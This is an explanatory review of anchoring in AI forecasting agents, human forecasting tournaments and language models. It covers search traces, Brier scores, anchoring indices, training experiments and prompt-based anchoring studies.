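# Anchoring in AI forecasting agents and its effect on how much they research

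## What is an AI forecasting agent, and what would it mean for one to anchor?

An AI forecasting agent researches a question about the future, such as whether a parliament will pass a bill by December or how many cars Tesla will deliver next quarter. It returns a probability, or a distribution when the answer is a quantity. The agent consists of a language model, search tools and a surrounding program. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) calls this program a "scaffold" and describes how it takes the model through a long research process with prompts, tools and advice on when to start subagents. Using an agent is much like using any other AI, but slower and more expensive.

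An agent often starts with an existing estimate. This may be the user's own guess, last month's forecast, or the price on a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price works as a probability. The estimate can be the best single piece of evidence available, but the agent can also rely on it too much. Anchoring is the psychological term for giving a starting number or idea more weight than its reliability justifies. An agent that anchors can give a final answer too close to the starting estimate, and it might search less or search mainly for material that supports that estimate.

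By late 2026, the best agents forecast about as well as the best people. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with a record of top accuracy in forecasting tournaments, on the institute's own benchmark. The institute could not statistically distinguish several of the systems from the superforecasters. For the leading system, from the company Cassi AI, the test of equal accuracy gave p = 0.41, meaning that two equally good forecasters would show a gap at least that large, in that direction, about four times in ten. However, the institute last polled superforecasters in 2024 and has had to extrapolate their accuracy since.

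Metaculus, a forecasting platform, has bots and a team of ten professional forecasters answer the same questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals beat the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question (p = 0.935), which is no real evidence of a gap. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was 20.03 points. Four of the ten professionals still outscored every individual bot.

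Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, disputes the parity finding. Its reply, *Not So Fast*, objects that nobody has explored whether the top systems forecast independently or merely aggregate market prices. If they mostly aggregate, part of their accuracy comes from the traders who set those prices.

### One question, from text to forecast

AI forecasters can be more or less agentic. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) describes a range from a model that reads the question once and gives a probability to systems that search the open web and keep adding to their evidence.

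Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, print two complete search traces, showing the queries, the pages opened and the model's notes. Their study used pastcasting, in which agents forecast questions that have already resolved, using only documents from before the outcome. One question was whether Nigeria's Academic Staff Union of Universities (ASUU) would declare a nationwide strike of at least seven consecutive days, starting between 15 October and 31 December 2025. The union had begun a two-week warning strike on 13 October, but it did not count because it started two days before the window opened.

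The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and had up to ten rounds of tool calls. In each round, the model wrote a note, requested searches or pages, and received the results. The agent first restated the resolution criteria. It then ran three broad queries, such as "ASUU strike 2025 latest news Nigeria", and two narrower ones, and read three news articles. In one note, it treated the question as settled because the current strike had lasted long enough. Two turns later it noticed the mistake and considered whether a *new* strike would follow. It ran five more queries, read four more pages, and answered 72%.

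Its main evidence was the union's announced plan to move from an ultimatum to a warning strike and then an indefinite strike, and the union president's remark that the next phase "will be total and there will be no going back". A second run gave 75%. A stronger forecaster, which the same researchers built by combining several methods for improving accuracy, gave 30%. Its reasons were progress in the negotiations, the union's habit of allowing the government a grace period, and the Christmas closure of the universities. The union suspended the warning strike on 22 October and signed a new agreement with the government on 23 December, so the answer was No.

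The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for Yes and 0 for No. Lower scores are better. The agent's 72% scores (0.72 − 0)² = 0.518, and the stronger forecaster's 30% scores 0.09. If a qualifying strike had gone ahead, the same two forecasts would have scored 0.078 and 0.49. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 whatever the outcome.

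The score on a single question is mostly luck, so researchers average over many questions, which makes the differences in score small. The Opus agent averaged 0.131 over all 1,417 questions in the study. Liptay and colleagues point out that even a difference of 0.010 amounts to a 10-point advantage on every question.

Operators often run an agent several times and combine the answers. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) averages five runs per question by default. Averaging across different models also helps. On the 1,367 questions that Liptay and colleagues used for this comparison, the mean of four agents scored 0.125, against 0.130 for the best single agent (lower is better). Averaging reduces the noise that differs between runs, but not a bias that every run shares. Averaging 72% and 75% would not have helped with the Nigerian strike.

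In some designs, the model controls much less of the process. The in-house bots at Metaculus receive a news summary from a separate search service and base their forecast on it. A number in the prompt could change how such a bot interprets the summary, but the forecasting model does not control how much research takes place.

### Where a starting number can enter

An anchor most obviously enters through the prompt, as a market price, a user's guess or an earlier forecast. Murphy includes the market price "as an anchor" and reports that this substantially improves forecasts on market questions. *TimeSeek* (2026), which tests ten models on 150 prediction markets, withholds market prices "to prevent anchoring". Anchoring is treated as a help in one paper and a hazard in the other, but the two need not contradict each other, because a designer may include the price to get the most accurate forecast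 or hide it to learn what the model can do unaided.

A base rate, or how often similar events have happened before, can come from the designer or the model. Murphy supplies one for questions about data series such as share prices, but it has a negligible effect on the agent, which finds better data by searching. *Hindcast* (2026) has the model first state its own prior probability without considering its search evidence, then move away from that prior in proportion to how lopsided the evidence is. The prompt for the Metaculus bots contains no number but includes a reminder that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo.

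Early search results can also set a starting point, even when they contain no probability. The agent forecasting the Nigerian strike was given no number, and based its 72% estimate on what it read about an escalating dispute. Liptay and colleagues describe this as anchoring on the union's escalation sequence, using the word in the looser sense where the anchor is an idea rather than a number.

An agent could also anchor on its own running estimate. After each step, Murphy's agent writes down a probability, with the evidence for and against, and carries the record into the next step. In one example, all five runs began at 50% and soon diverged as their searches turned up different material. Keeping the record made forecasts on market questions much steadier from run to run for two of the three models in the study, and those two also became more accurate. Their forecasts could still have been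 slower to move away from earlier estimates, which an average score can't show.

Finally, anchoring could occur at aggregation, if the model that merges several runs can see their probabilities. Murphy describes an existing system, the AIA Forecaster, that passes on each run's reasoning but not its probability.

### Measuring the pull of an anchor

The classic demonstration of anchoring comes from Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They asked people to estimate quantities such as the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. Before each estimate, the experimenters spun a wheel of fortune in front of them to produce a number between 0 and 100. People first said whether the true value was higher or lower than that number, then gave their own estimate. The median estimate was 25 among those who got 10 from the wheel and 45 among those who got 65. Paying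 people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

People also anchor on numbers they produce themselves. Tversky and Kahneman gave two groups of high school students five seconds to estimate a product. The group that saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median estimate of 2,250, and the group that saw the same numbers in ascending order gave a median of 512. The correct answer is 40,320. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation was that the students multiplied the first few terms and then adjusted too little from that result. This kind of anchoring is the closer parallel to an agent that carries a running estimate from one search to the next.

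Researchers measure the effect with an anchoring index, which is the difference between the answers given after a high and a low anchor, divided by the difference between the anchors. Suppose anchors of 20% and 80% produce median answers of 35% and 50%. The index is (50 − 35) / (80 − 20) = 0.25. An index of 0 means the anchor made no difference, and 1 means the answers moved as far as the anchors did. The index for the wheel of fortune experiment is 20 / 55, or about 0.36. An absurd anchor may work differently from a plausible one, so it helps to choose anchors by rule. Jacowitz and Kahneman, in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, collected estimates from a separate calibration group and set their anchors at the 15th and 85th percentiles of those estimates.

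Suppose the agent's answer is a weighted average of the supplied estimate, *s*, and the probability suggested by its own research, *r*, so that it answers *w* × *s* + (1 − *w*) × *r*. If *r* stays the same whatever *s* is, the anchoring index equals *w*, the weight on the supplied estimate.

### When a number deserves its weight

A positive index proves bias only when the anchor carries no information, as with the wheel of fortune. When the anchor is a market price, a positive index doesn't prove bias, because the price reflects what traders with money at stake know.

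In the simplest case, where both estimates are free of systematic error and their remaining errors are independent, the most accurate mixture weights each estimate by the inverse of its error variance. If the supplied estimate is typically off by 20 percentage points and the agent's own research by 10, the best *w* is 10² / (10² + 20²) = 0.2. If the two are equally good, it is 0.5. If the supplied estimate is a random number, it is zero. An index of 0.25 would therefore be about right in the first case, too low in the second and unjustified in the third. Real cases are messier, partly because agents read much of the same news as the traders do, so the errors are not independent. The test is still whether the weight rises and falls with the reliability of the source.

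Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, makes the argument using an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues, who asked online workers to predict whether students would pass a class and showed them a statistical model's recommendation. The experimenters told the workers the model was 85% accurate and chose practice examples to match. On the test items, they flipped eight of the model's predictions, which lowered its accuracy to 58%. They counted agreement with the flipped predictions as a sign of anchoring.

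Collins objects that the workers were making reasonable use of what the experimenters had told them. The recommendation was a Bayesian prior, meaning a belief held before new evidence, and its stated accuracy made it a strong one. He also reads the charts from a second experiment as showing a trade-off, in which workers who rejected more of the wrong recommendations also rejected more of the right ones, and overall accuracy hardly changed. He thinks the more common problem is that people give good advice too little weight. When people adjust the output of a decent statistical model, they often make it worse.

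His evidence is about people who take advice from machines, and how far the same tendency holds for a machine that takes advice from a market needs to be tested, but the logic still applies. An agent that stays near a good market price may be doing exactly what it should, and a study that counts closeness to the price as anchoring will find bias where there is none. The argument does not justify giving any weight to a number that the agent has every reason to regard as arbitrary.

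Reliability also varies with the kind of question. *When Should Forecasting Agents Reason?* (Wang, 2026) compared simple automated methods on one set of ForecastBench questions. On armed-conflict data, forecasts from historical frequencies had a Brier score of 0.111, against 0.154 for a multi-agent method intended for questions where a crowd forecast exists. On questions from the prediction market Polymarket, the multi-agent method did better, with 0.017 against 0.021. This second comparison is weak because it covers only 70 questions and both scores are excellent. Still, a fixed rule such as "always trust the prior" or "always reason afresh" would be wrong for some questions in the set.

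### Amount, direction and use

The index describes final answers, and it equals the weight on the supplied estimate only if the agent's research stays the same. But an agent that receives a confident number may stop searching early, or it may search just as long but look for support for that number. It may also do balanced research and then disregard what it found. These behaviors can all produce the same index but need different remedies, so a study needs to measure three things separately: how much the agent researches (its research effort, in searches, pages opened, tokens or cost), which way that research leans, and whether the evidence changes the answer.

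In the Nigerian case, the agent did an ordinary amount of research. It sent ten queries and opened seven pages, and Liptay and colleagues give 10 to 20 tool calls and 5 to 20 full pages as typical. The direction of its research is more doubtful, because seven of the ten queries contained the word "indefinite" and none were about a suspension or a settlement. Some of that is fair, since only a new strike could count. The agent's clearest fault was in how it used evidence. It read the union's statement that the union would meet again before deciding on further action, and paraphrased it in its notes, but left this condition out of its final analysis.

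The other published trace more clearly separates where an agent searches from how it uses what it finds. The question was whether Brazil's lower house would approve a long-stalled bill on the circular economy by the end of 2025. It approved the bill on 29 October, twelve days before Brazil opened the COP30 climate summit, which gave the government a strong reason to want the bill passed. The stronger forecaster anticipated this and gave 70%. The Opus agent's first run made 17 searches about bill numbers and procedure, none of which mentioned COP30 or the climate, and answered 30%. Its second run found the summit through a broader query but still answered 35%, because it gave more weight to the bill's record of delays. More procedural searches would not have helped the first run, and the second run had already found the fact it needed.

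The two traces don't show how common such failures are, because both come from a review of 130 of the agent's weakest forecasts, in which expert forecasters found significant reasoning errors in 24. Neither trace involved a supplied estimate. To establish that a number causes such failures, an experimenter has to ask the same agent the same question with the number, without it, and with a different number, then compare the search traces as well as the answers.

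## What do forecasting tournaments show about anchoring and debiasing in people?

Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied anchoring by giving people different starting numbers and comparing their answers. Forecasting tournaments later followed thousands of people for months at a time as they answered questions about real events. This let researchers see how people revise their estimates as news arrives, and whether training improves those estimates.

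### How well anchoring replicates

Anchoring occurs reliably when the starting number might be relevant. Jacowitz and Kahneman asked 156 psychology students at Berkeley to estimate 15 quantities, including the length of the Mississippi River. One group gave estimates without seeing an anchor. The other two first judged whether the river was longer or shorter than an anchor. *What have I just done?*, a later study of anchoring, reports that this anchor was 70 miles for one group and 2,000 for the other. The median estimates were 800 miles with no anchor, 300 after the low one and 1,500 after the high one. The anchoring index is (1,500 − 300) / (2,000 − 70) = 0.62, well above the 0.36 for the wheel of fortune. The river is about 2,300 miles long, so the high anchor made estimates more accurate.

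In 2014 the Many Labs project, in which psychologists around the world repeat well-known experiments, asked about 5,000 people four such questions and found the effect again. The gap between the high and low groups was smaller than in the original on every question. Many Labs also told people as a fact that the quantity was above or below the anchor, whereas the original had only asked them to judge whether it was. That makes the result harder to call a bias, because a true statement of that kind is evidence about the quantity. Even so, few psychologists doubt the basic effect. The textbook chapter *Anchoring effect* counts it "among the most robust and easily replicated findings in psychology" and advises teachers that 20 participants are enough for a classroom demonstration.

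The evidence for anchoring is much weaker when people have no reason to think the number is relevant. In 2003, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec asked 55 MBA students whether they would buy products such as a bottle of wine at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked for the most they would pay. Students with higher digits offered more for all six products, and Bergman and colleagues got similar results in Sweden in 2010. But Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis found no effect in 2012, and neither did Ioannidis and Offerman in 2020. Both of those teams made the randomness obvious by rolling dice in front of the participants, and both asked for selling prices instead of buying prices. It isn't clear which change mattered, since the wheel of fortune was also visibly random and still produced anchoring.

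Anchors also have less effect on people who know something about the subject, which is roughly what good reasoning requires. In Jacowitz and Kahneman's data, the effect was very large for the number of babies born per day and small for the distance from San Francisco to New York.

### An hour of training

The Good Judgment Project, a university research team, won a forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, between 2011 and 2015, and ran experiments within it. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) covers the first two years, in which participants forecast 199 events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012.

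In the first year, the project randomly assigned 1,593 people to probability training, scenario training or no training, and to one of three ways of working. Probability training taught people to look for reference classes, which are groups of similar past events that supply a base rate. It also taught them to average the estimates of models, polls and experts, and to avoid overconfidence, confirmation bias and neglect of base rates. Scenario training taught people to imagine more possible futures, use decision trees and avoid predicting too much change. Each course took about 45 minutes. People worked alone, alone but able to see the distribution of other people's forecasts, or in teams of up to 25. The project ran prediction markets separately.

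The tournament added the squared errors for Yes and No, so its Brier scores run from 0 to 2, twice the usual scale, and a 50% forecast scores 0.5. Mellers and colleagues give these first-year averages for questions that stayed open for at least a month:

| How people worked | First week, no training | First week, probability training | Last week, no training | Last week, probability training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
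| Alone | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Alone, seeing the crowd's forecasts | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| In teams | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.19 |

The benefit of training lasted the whole season of eight to ten months and appeared in all four years. Trained forecasters beat untrained ones by about 10% in the first year, 12% in the second, 6% in the third and 7% in the fourth. In the second year, the untrained group included some people who had taken scenario training the year before, which should have made the difference harder to detect.

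The experiment can't show whether reduced anchoring caused this gain. The course covered biases and taught people how to choose a starting point, but nobody received only the lesson on base rates or only the warnings about bias, so the experiment measured only the effect of the whole course. Scenario training, which had a quite different syllabus, also helped, though Mellers and colleagues found it somewhat less effective than probability training. When the project later looked only at people who had attempted more than 30 questions, the two courses had about the same effect, at 11% and 10% better than no training.

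The way trained people revised their forecasts also counts against the anchoring explanation. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) found that trained forecasters changed their estimates by an average of 19 percentage points at a time, against 22 for untrained ones. If training had taught them to rely less on their first estimates, they should have moved further from them. In the paper's mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step, smaller changes accounted for 29% of the benefit of training (95% interval 9% to 55%), and more frequent changes for 17%, with an interval that includes zero. A lower tendency to re-enter the same forecast accounted for less than 1%. These shares are rough, because small changes may be a sign of a better first forecast.

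In the fourth year, trained forecasters could tick a box to show which principle from the course they had used. Forecasts that cited comparison classes (the course's name for reference classes) were more accurate than the rest. Forecasts that cited "adjust and update", the principle closest to a remedy for anchoring, were no more accurate (p = 0.948). Forecasters chose which boxes to tick, so this is only a correlation, but it again suggests that the gain came more from better initial estimates than from freer adjustment afterwards.

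The trained group also did not put in more time. That year they reported spending 3.7 hours a week on forecasting and writing, compared with 4.1 for the untrained group, which is not a significant difference.

### Small steps from a good start

Atanasov and colleagues studied 515 of the project's forecasters on 481 questions. They measured how often each person changed a forecast, by how much, and how often they re-entered the same number, which the study calls a confirmation. In one example, a forecaster gives Bashar al-Assad a 25% chance of ceasing to be president of Syria by May 2020. She confirms the 25%, raises it to 45%, then cuts it to 9%. Her average step is (20 + 36) / 2 = 28 points.

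They measured these habits on one half of the questions and accuracy on the other half, so that a lucky run couldn't produce the correlation by itself. An untrained forecaster with average habits, including steps of 20 points, would score 0.36. The predicted score improves to 0.33 with steps of 10 points and worsens to 0.39 with steps of 31. How often people forecast mattered about as much, with a predicted score of 0.33 for someone who made 2.8 forecasts per question and 0.39 for someone who made 1.1. Confirmations mattered less, with a predicted score of 0.35 for people who hardly ever confirmed and 0.37 for people who confirmed 37% of the time. Superforecasters fit the pattern, with 5.1 forecasts per question and steps of 11 points.

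Starting from a base rate and moving in small steps resembles anchoring, but differs in how good the starting forecast is. People who moved in small steps did so because their first forecasts were already more accurate and needed little correction. Their advantage had shrunk by the last forecasts. Frequent updaters' first forecasts were of ordinary accuracy, and they gained their advantage later.

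If the evidence justifies a forecast of 30%, and two forecasters each make two 5-point updates towards it, one who started at a base rate of 20% will reach 30%, while one who started at an arbitrary 65% will still be at 55%. The size of their updates alone would not distinguish them.

Atanasov and colleagues also checked whether people were updating their forecasts too little. They took each person's real sequence of forecasts, made every update up to 30% larger or smaller, and scored the resulting final forecast. Updates 20% to 30% larger would have improved the average score by only 0.3%, while smaller updates would have worsened it by up to 4%. About 65% of forecasters would have gained from larger updates and 25% from smaller ones. So people stayed slightly too close to their starting points, but this barely hurt their scores. By comparison, those who naturally made small updates scored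 about 30% better on their last forecasts than those who made large ones.

A second test, however, found that forecasts across the tournament moved too much. If a forecaster's probabilities are coherent, the squared changes on a question should add up, on average, to *p*(1 − *p*) by the time the answer is known, where *p* is the first forecast. The forecaster in the Syrian example started at 25%, which gives an expected total of 0.1875. Assad stayed, so her changes come to 0.20² + 0.36² + 0.09² = 0.178, close to that total. In the tournament, only the people who took small steps moved about the right amount. The two results are compatible, because a person can swing back and forth on unimportant news and still end up too close to the first forecast.

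Forecasters can also make a series of small changes in the same direction without being anchored. One question in September 2011 asked whether there would be a lethal confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. Mellers and colleagues report that their best forecasters began at roughly 20%, the base rate for a four-month period, and gradually went lower. This was correct because, if the risk is constant, a 20% chance over four months leaves only 1 − √0.8, or 10.6%, for the last two, so the forecast should fall steadily when nothing happens. Then, on 11 December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on the question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone, but one surprise is weak evidence about how well the method works.

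Updating less than the evidence seems to warrant can also be justified in theory. A Bayesian forecaster updates as far as their model implies, which is a problem if the model is wrong. *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (2025) analyses a more conservative rule that limits the damage in that case and still reaches the truth if the model is right. The result applies to learning over a long series of observations, so it doesn't justify ignoring one decisive piece of news.

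These findings concern people who revise their own estimates, and may not extend to estimates that come from somebody else. Atanasov and colleagues contrast their results with a 2009 study by Fildes and colleagues, in which experts adjusted a statistical model's forecasts. Small adjustments made those forecasts worse and large ones improved them. Atanasov and colleagues suggest that people can judge how far to trust their own earlier estimates because they know how they arrived at them, and that the experts may have made small changes mainly to look attentive. An agent given an estimate is in the position of those experts, because it often can't see how the number was produced.

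### Seeing other people's forecasts

The tournament did test one kind of supplied estimate, since only some people could see the crowd's forecasts. Those people were more accurate on average, although Mellers and colleagues had thought they might copy the most popular answer without thinking, and perhaps some did. Teams, which shared news articles and reasons as well as numbers, were more accurate still, and people who commented more tended to be more accurate.

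These scores are for individuals, whereas a crowd's average is accurate only if its members' errors cancel out. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, tested this on 144 students in Zurich, in groups of 12. The students estimated six quantities, such as the number of assaults in Switzerland in 2006, and answered each question five times. Between answers, they saw either the group's average, everyone's individual estimates, or nothing. They earned money for accuracy, so they had no financial reason to conform.

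Students who saw other people's answers moved their own estimates closer together. Their combined estimate did not become significantly more accurate, but they became more confident. Students who did not see other people's answers hardly changed their estimates.

This can happen because the squared error of a group's average always equals the average squared error of its members minus their diversity, which is the average squared distance of their guesses from the group's average. Suppose the truth is 100 and two people guess 60 and 120. Their average is 90, so the group's squared error is 100. The members' average squared error is (1,600 + 400) / 2 = 1,000, and their diversity is 900. After seeing each other's guesses, they move to 80 and 100. Both guesses are now more accurate, and the members' average squared error falls to 200, but their diversity falls to 100, so the group's squared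 error is still 100.

This is also why both sides of the published debate are partly right. In *Social influence benefits the wisdom of individuals in the crowd*, Farrell (2011) emphasized the benefit to individual members. In their reply, Rauhut, Lorenz and colleagues (2011) wrote of a "collective tunnel vision". *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale* describes the same division in the wider literature, where some researchers expect other people's answers to ground an estimate and others expect them to cause herding.

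The Zurich result also depends on what the students saw. A few enormous guesses distorted the simple average. For assaults, the first estimates averaged 135,051, when the true number was 9,272. Most people had guessed too low, so even a badly inflated average could pull them in the right direction, and Lorenz and colleagues acknowledge that the group's error fell slightly. The students also had only their own knowledge and each other's guesses, whereas the tournament's forecasters could read the news, which makes them a better comparison for an agent that searches. But Mellers and colleagues report scores only for individuals, so we can't tell whether a shared number made the combined forecast better or worse.

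Discussion can also leave people's views almost unchanged. From June to October 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as nuclear war, pandemics and AI. The organisers paid bonuses for persuasive arguments. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, few people changed their minds, even among the most active. The median specialist gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster 1%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) concludes that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months.

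Some of that may be anchoring on one's own first answer, but participants who commented on the announcement gave more ordinary explanations. One recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast, then often waiting more than a week for a response, by which time they had forgotten the details. The same person found most other people's notes hastily written. Another doubted that comment threads could handle such complicated disagreements. If these participants were typical, people engaged with too little of the opposing evidence for the tournament to show whether they would have resisted it. We also can't yet say which side should have moved.

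### Percentages or odds

Changing how the institute asked the question affected estimates far more than four months of argument did. The institute surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up, respondents from the same sample first saw ten examples of known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then gave their estimates by filling in the X in "1 in X". The median estimates were now 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. The original medians were 750,000 and 600,000 times as high.

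The follow-up changed two things, so the effect often described as anchoring could also be due to framing, a change of format that leaves the content the same. It added examples, which could have worked as anchors, and the new answers did land near the 1 in 10 million given for a future president. It also replaced percentages with odds. People mostly see percentages used for substantial chances, as in elections, and odds like "one in a million" used for lotteries. One commenter proposed separating the explanations by showing some people the same rare events as percentages and others only common events as odds.

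Either way, the result shows that many people had no stable number in mind. It doesn't show which answer was better or whether experts would shift as much. A Forecasting Research Institute employee, writing in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, because most specialists already had considered views and superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities. Another commenter replied that a shift of even three or four orders of magnitude, instead of six, would still make a massive difference to risk estimates.

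### What software could copy

The training given to human forecasters is easy to adapt for language models. A prompt can require a base rate and ask the model to average several estimates, and it costs very little to run. A separate experiment is needed to test whether this works on a language model as it did on people, since its training data probably already includes all of this advice.

The measurements are even easier to apply to AI agents. If an agent saves each forecast, its operator has a complete record of its steps and confirmations and can apply the rescaling test of Atanasov and colleagues without running the agent again. If the saved forecasts would have scored better with every step 20% larger, the agent is staying too close to its starting point. The test works whether the agent starts from a market price or from its own estimate.

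However, telling an agent to update its forecasts in small steps would be a mistake. Atanasov and colleagues warn against reading their results as such advice. The course never recommended small steps in general, and artificially shrinking people's steps made their forecasts worse.

Update frequency would also mean something different for an agent than for a person. Frequent updaters logged in more and clicked on more news links, so frequency was partly a sign of how much they researched. An agent's operator usually decides how often it runs, so daily updates are not evidence of diligence. People who updated in small steps clicked on no more links than others, and Atanasov and colleagues suggest that step size reflects how well someone processes information. Neither measure shows which side of a question a person's reading favored.

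Practice is harder to reproduce in a language model. Tournament forecasters received scores when questions closed and had months to learn from them. A model learns from earlier questions only if a developer trains it on the results or an operator puts its past record into the prompt.

Money seems to have mattered less than one might expect. The project paid people $150 or $250 a year for taking part, regardless of accuracy. Accurate forecasters earned a place on the leaderboard, and the top 2% earned the title of superforecaster. An AI agent has no such reputation to protect. It also doesn't get tired during a long tournament, and it doesn't forget its reasoning while it waits for a reply if its program keeps the notes.

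The variety of a human crowd may be the hardest thing to reproduce with AI agents. Hundreds of forecasters bring different knowledge and make different mistakes, while twelve runs of the same model share most of their knowledge and mistakes. Showing all twelve runs the same market price could remove some of the remaining differences. Each run might then become more accurate without improving their average, as happened with the two guesses of 60 and 120.

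## Do language models anchor on numbers and wording in a prompt?

The simplest way to test a language model for anchoring is to remove its search tools and put all the information in the prompt. The model then can't do any research, so a number can only affect how it uses what it already has. These tests are also easy to repeat, because an experimenter can ask the same question hundreds of times with different numbers and the model won't remember the earlier versions.

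### Shifts in the probability of each answer

A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text, and open models let researchers read these probabilities. *Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) uses them to measure anchoring in variations on the wheel of fortune experiment. In one prompt, a spinner stops at 10 or 65 before the model estimates the percentage of Asian countries in the United Nations. Valencia-Clavijo computed the probability of each answer from "0%" to "100%", scaled the 101 probabilities to add up to 1, and used them as weights to average the answers. The anchoring effect is the average after 65 minus the average after 10.

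This method detects shifts that may not show up in a model's written answers. Suppose a model's most likely answer is 30% after either anchor, but the chance that it answers 50% rises from one in ten with one anchor to one in five with the other. Its average answer then goes up, even though its most likely answer doesn't change.

The six models were small and old: GPT-2, GPT-Neo-125M, Falcon-RW-1B, Phi-2, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2B, released between 2019 and early 2024. Most shifts were towards the anchor. Answers from Gemma-2B and Falcon-RW-1B shifted a lot, those from GPT-2, GPT-Neo and Phi-2 shifted less, and those from Llama-2-7B shifted erratically, sometimes away from the anchor. The median shift across the six models was 7.17 percentage points for anchors 55 points apart, an anchoring index of 0.13, compared with 0.36 for people in the original experiment. The comparison is loose because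 the human figure comes from a single question.

Valencia-Clavijo also tried to measure how much the number itself contributed. Including or omitting the scene, the anchor, the higher-or-lower question and the request for an estimate gives 16 possible prompts. The anchor's contribution, called its Banzhaf value, is the average change in an answer's log-probability when the anchor is added to each combination of the other parts. This value often failed to match the models' behavior. GPT-Neo's estimates, for instance, rose with the higher anchor, while the anchor's measured contribution usually fell. Some of the mismatch may come from the summary measure, which averages the contribution equally over all 101 answers. That average rises if the anchor makes percentages in general more likely, even if it doesn't favor high ones. The shift in the average answer is the more useful result.

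### Known facts and invented quantities

How strongly a model anchors depends heavily on whether it already has an answer. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) tested gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model that OpenAI released in August 2025. On general-knowledge questions, the median anchoring index was exactly 0. On questions about invented quantities, which the model could not have learned about in training, the index was between 0.90 and 1.01, so the model roughly repeated the anchor. People are less extreme and anchor substantially even on subjects they partly know.

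A model's confidence seems to affect anchoring more than its accuracy does. Owusu and Feldman (2026) tested versions of Llama and Qwen, two families of open models, with irrelevant numbers. The numbers had less effect on confident models, even when their answers were wrong. High anchors also had more effect than low ones. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) interprets the confidence result to mean that anchoring depends on how strongly a model favors its current answer, not only on a lack of factual knowledge.

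This makes it hard to apply results from trivia questions to forecasting. A model's training data contains the length of the Mississippi but not the result of next year's election. The model can still use base rates and news to estimate that result, so a forecast is somewhere between the known fact and the invented quantity. An index near 0 on trivia is therefore weak evidence that the same model would not anchor on a number in a forecasting question.

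### Newer models and longer reasoning

Studies disagree about whether newer models and reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, anchor less. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) found relatively mild anchoring in reasoning models. In a pricing test, *Anchoring Bias in Generative AI* found an anchoring index of about 13% for GPT-4o (2024) and 6% for GPT-4.5 (early 2025). The other models' answers in that test did not change with the anchor.

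However, *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) found no reduction in anchoring as models did more reasoning. Within a model family, the reasoning version was never less biased than the version without reasoning. The study had only five anchoring questions, so it could have missed a moderate improvement.

Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 model, also showed clear anchoring when running at high reasoning effort. *Value Leakage* (2026), which is mainly about how a model's values influence its answers, asked for estimates of quantities in the context of a bet about donations. The researchers set each bet's threshold at either the 20th or the 80th percentile, and the model usually gave much higher estimates when the threshold was high. This may not be a bias, because people who set up a bet normally choose a threshold near the plausible values.

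*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) tested the most recent models and collected its main data in October and November 2026. Estimates from OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 hardly moved when the prompt presented the anchor as the output of an unrelated random-number generator.

These results are consistent if the kind of question matters more than the model's age. Recent models resist anchoring when they can recall the answer or when the prompt labels the number as random. They still anchor when they have to estimate and the number might be relevant, as in the donation bets. Comparisons between generations also mix up anchoring with factual knowledge, because a newer model has learned more facts and would anchor less on trivia even if it handled unfamiliar numbers as its predecessor did. In Jhang's ten-question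 trial, gpt-6.1-sol and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash could already answer too many of the questions correctly, so Jhang dropped the planned significance tests of anchoring for both.

### Starting from an average or a recent value

In some tests, the anchor is part of the data the model has to work with. *AIM-Bench* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) had five models manage inventory. In the simplest task, the model orders stock for a single period without knowing what demand will be, and unsold stock is worthless. If an item costs 3 and sells for 12, each unsold item loses 3 and each missed sale loses 9 in profit, so the best order covers demand with probability 9 / (9 + 3) = 75%. If demand is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100, the best order is 75.

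People tend to start at the average demand, here 50, and adjust too little toward the best order, here 75. Zhao and colleagues measure this with an anchor factor, α, the share of the adjustment that the manager fails to make. A manager who orders 60 has adjusted by 10 of the 25 units, so α = 1 − 10/25 = 0.6. Most of the models showed this kind of bias. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, released in 2025, were the exceptions, but both did poorly on a separate task about orders along a supply chain.

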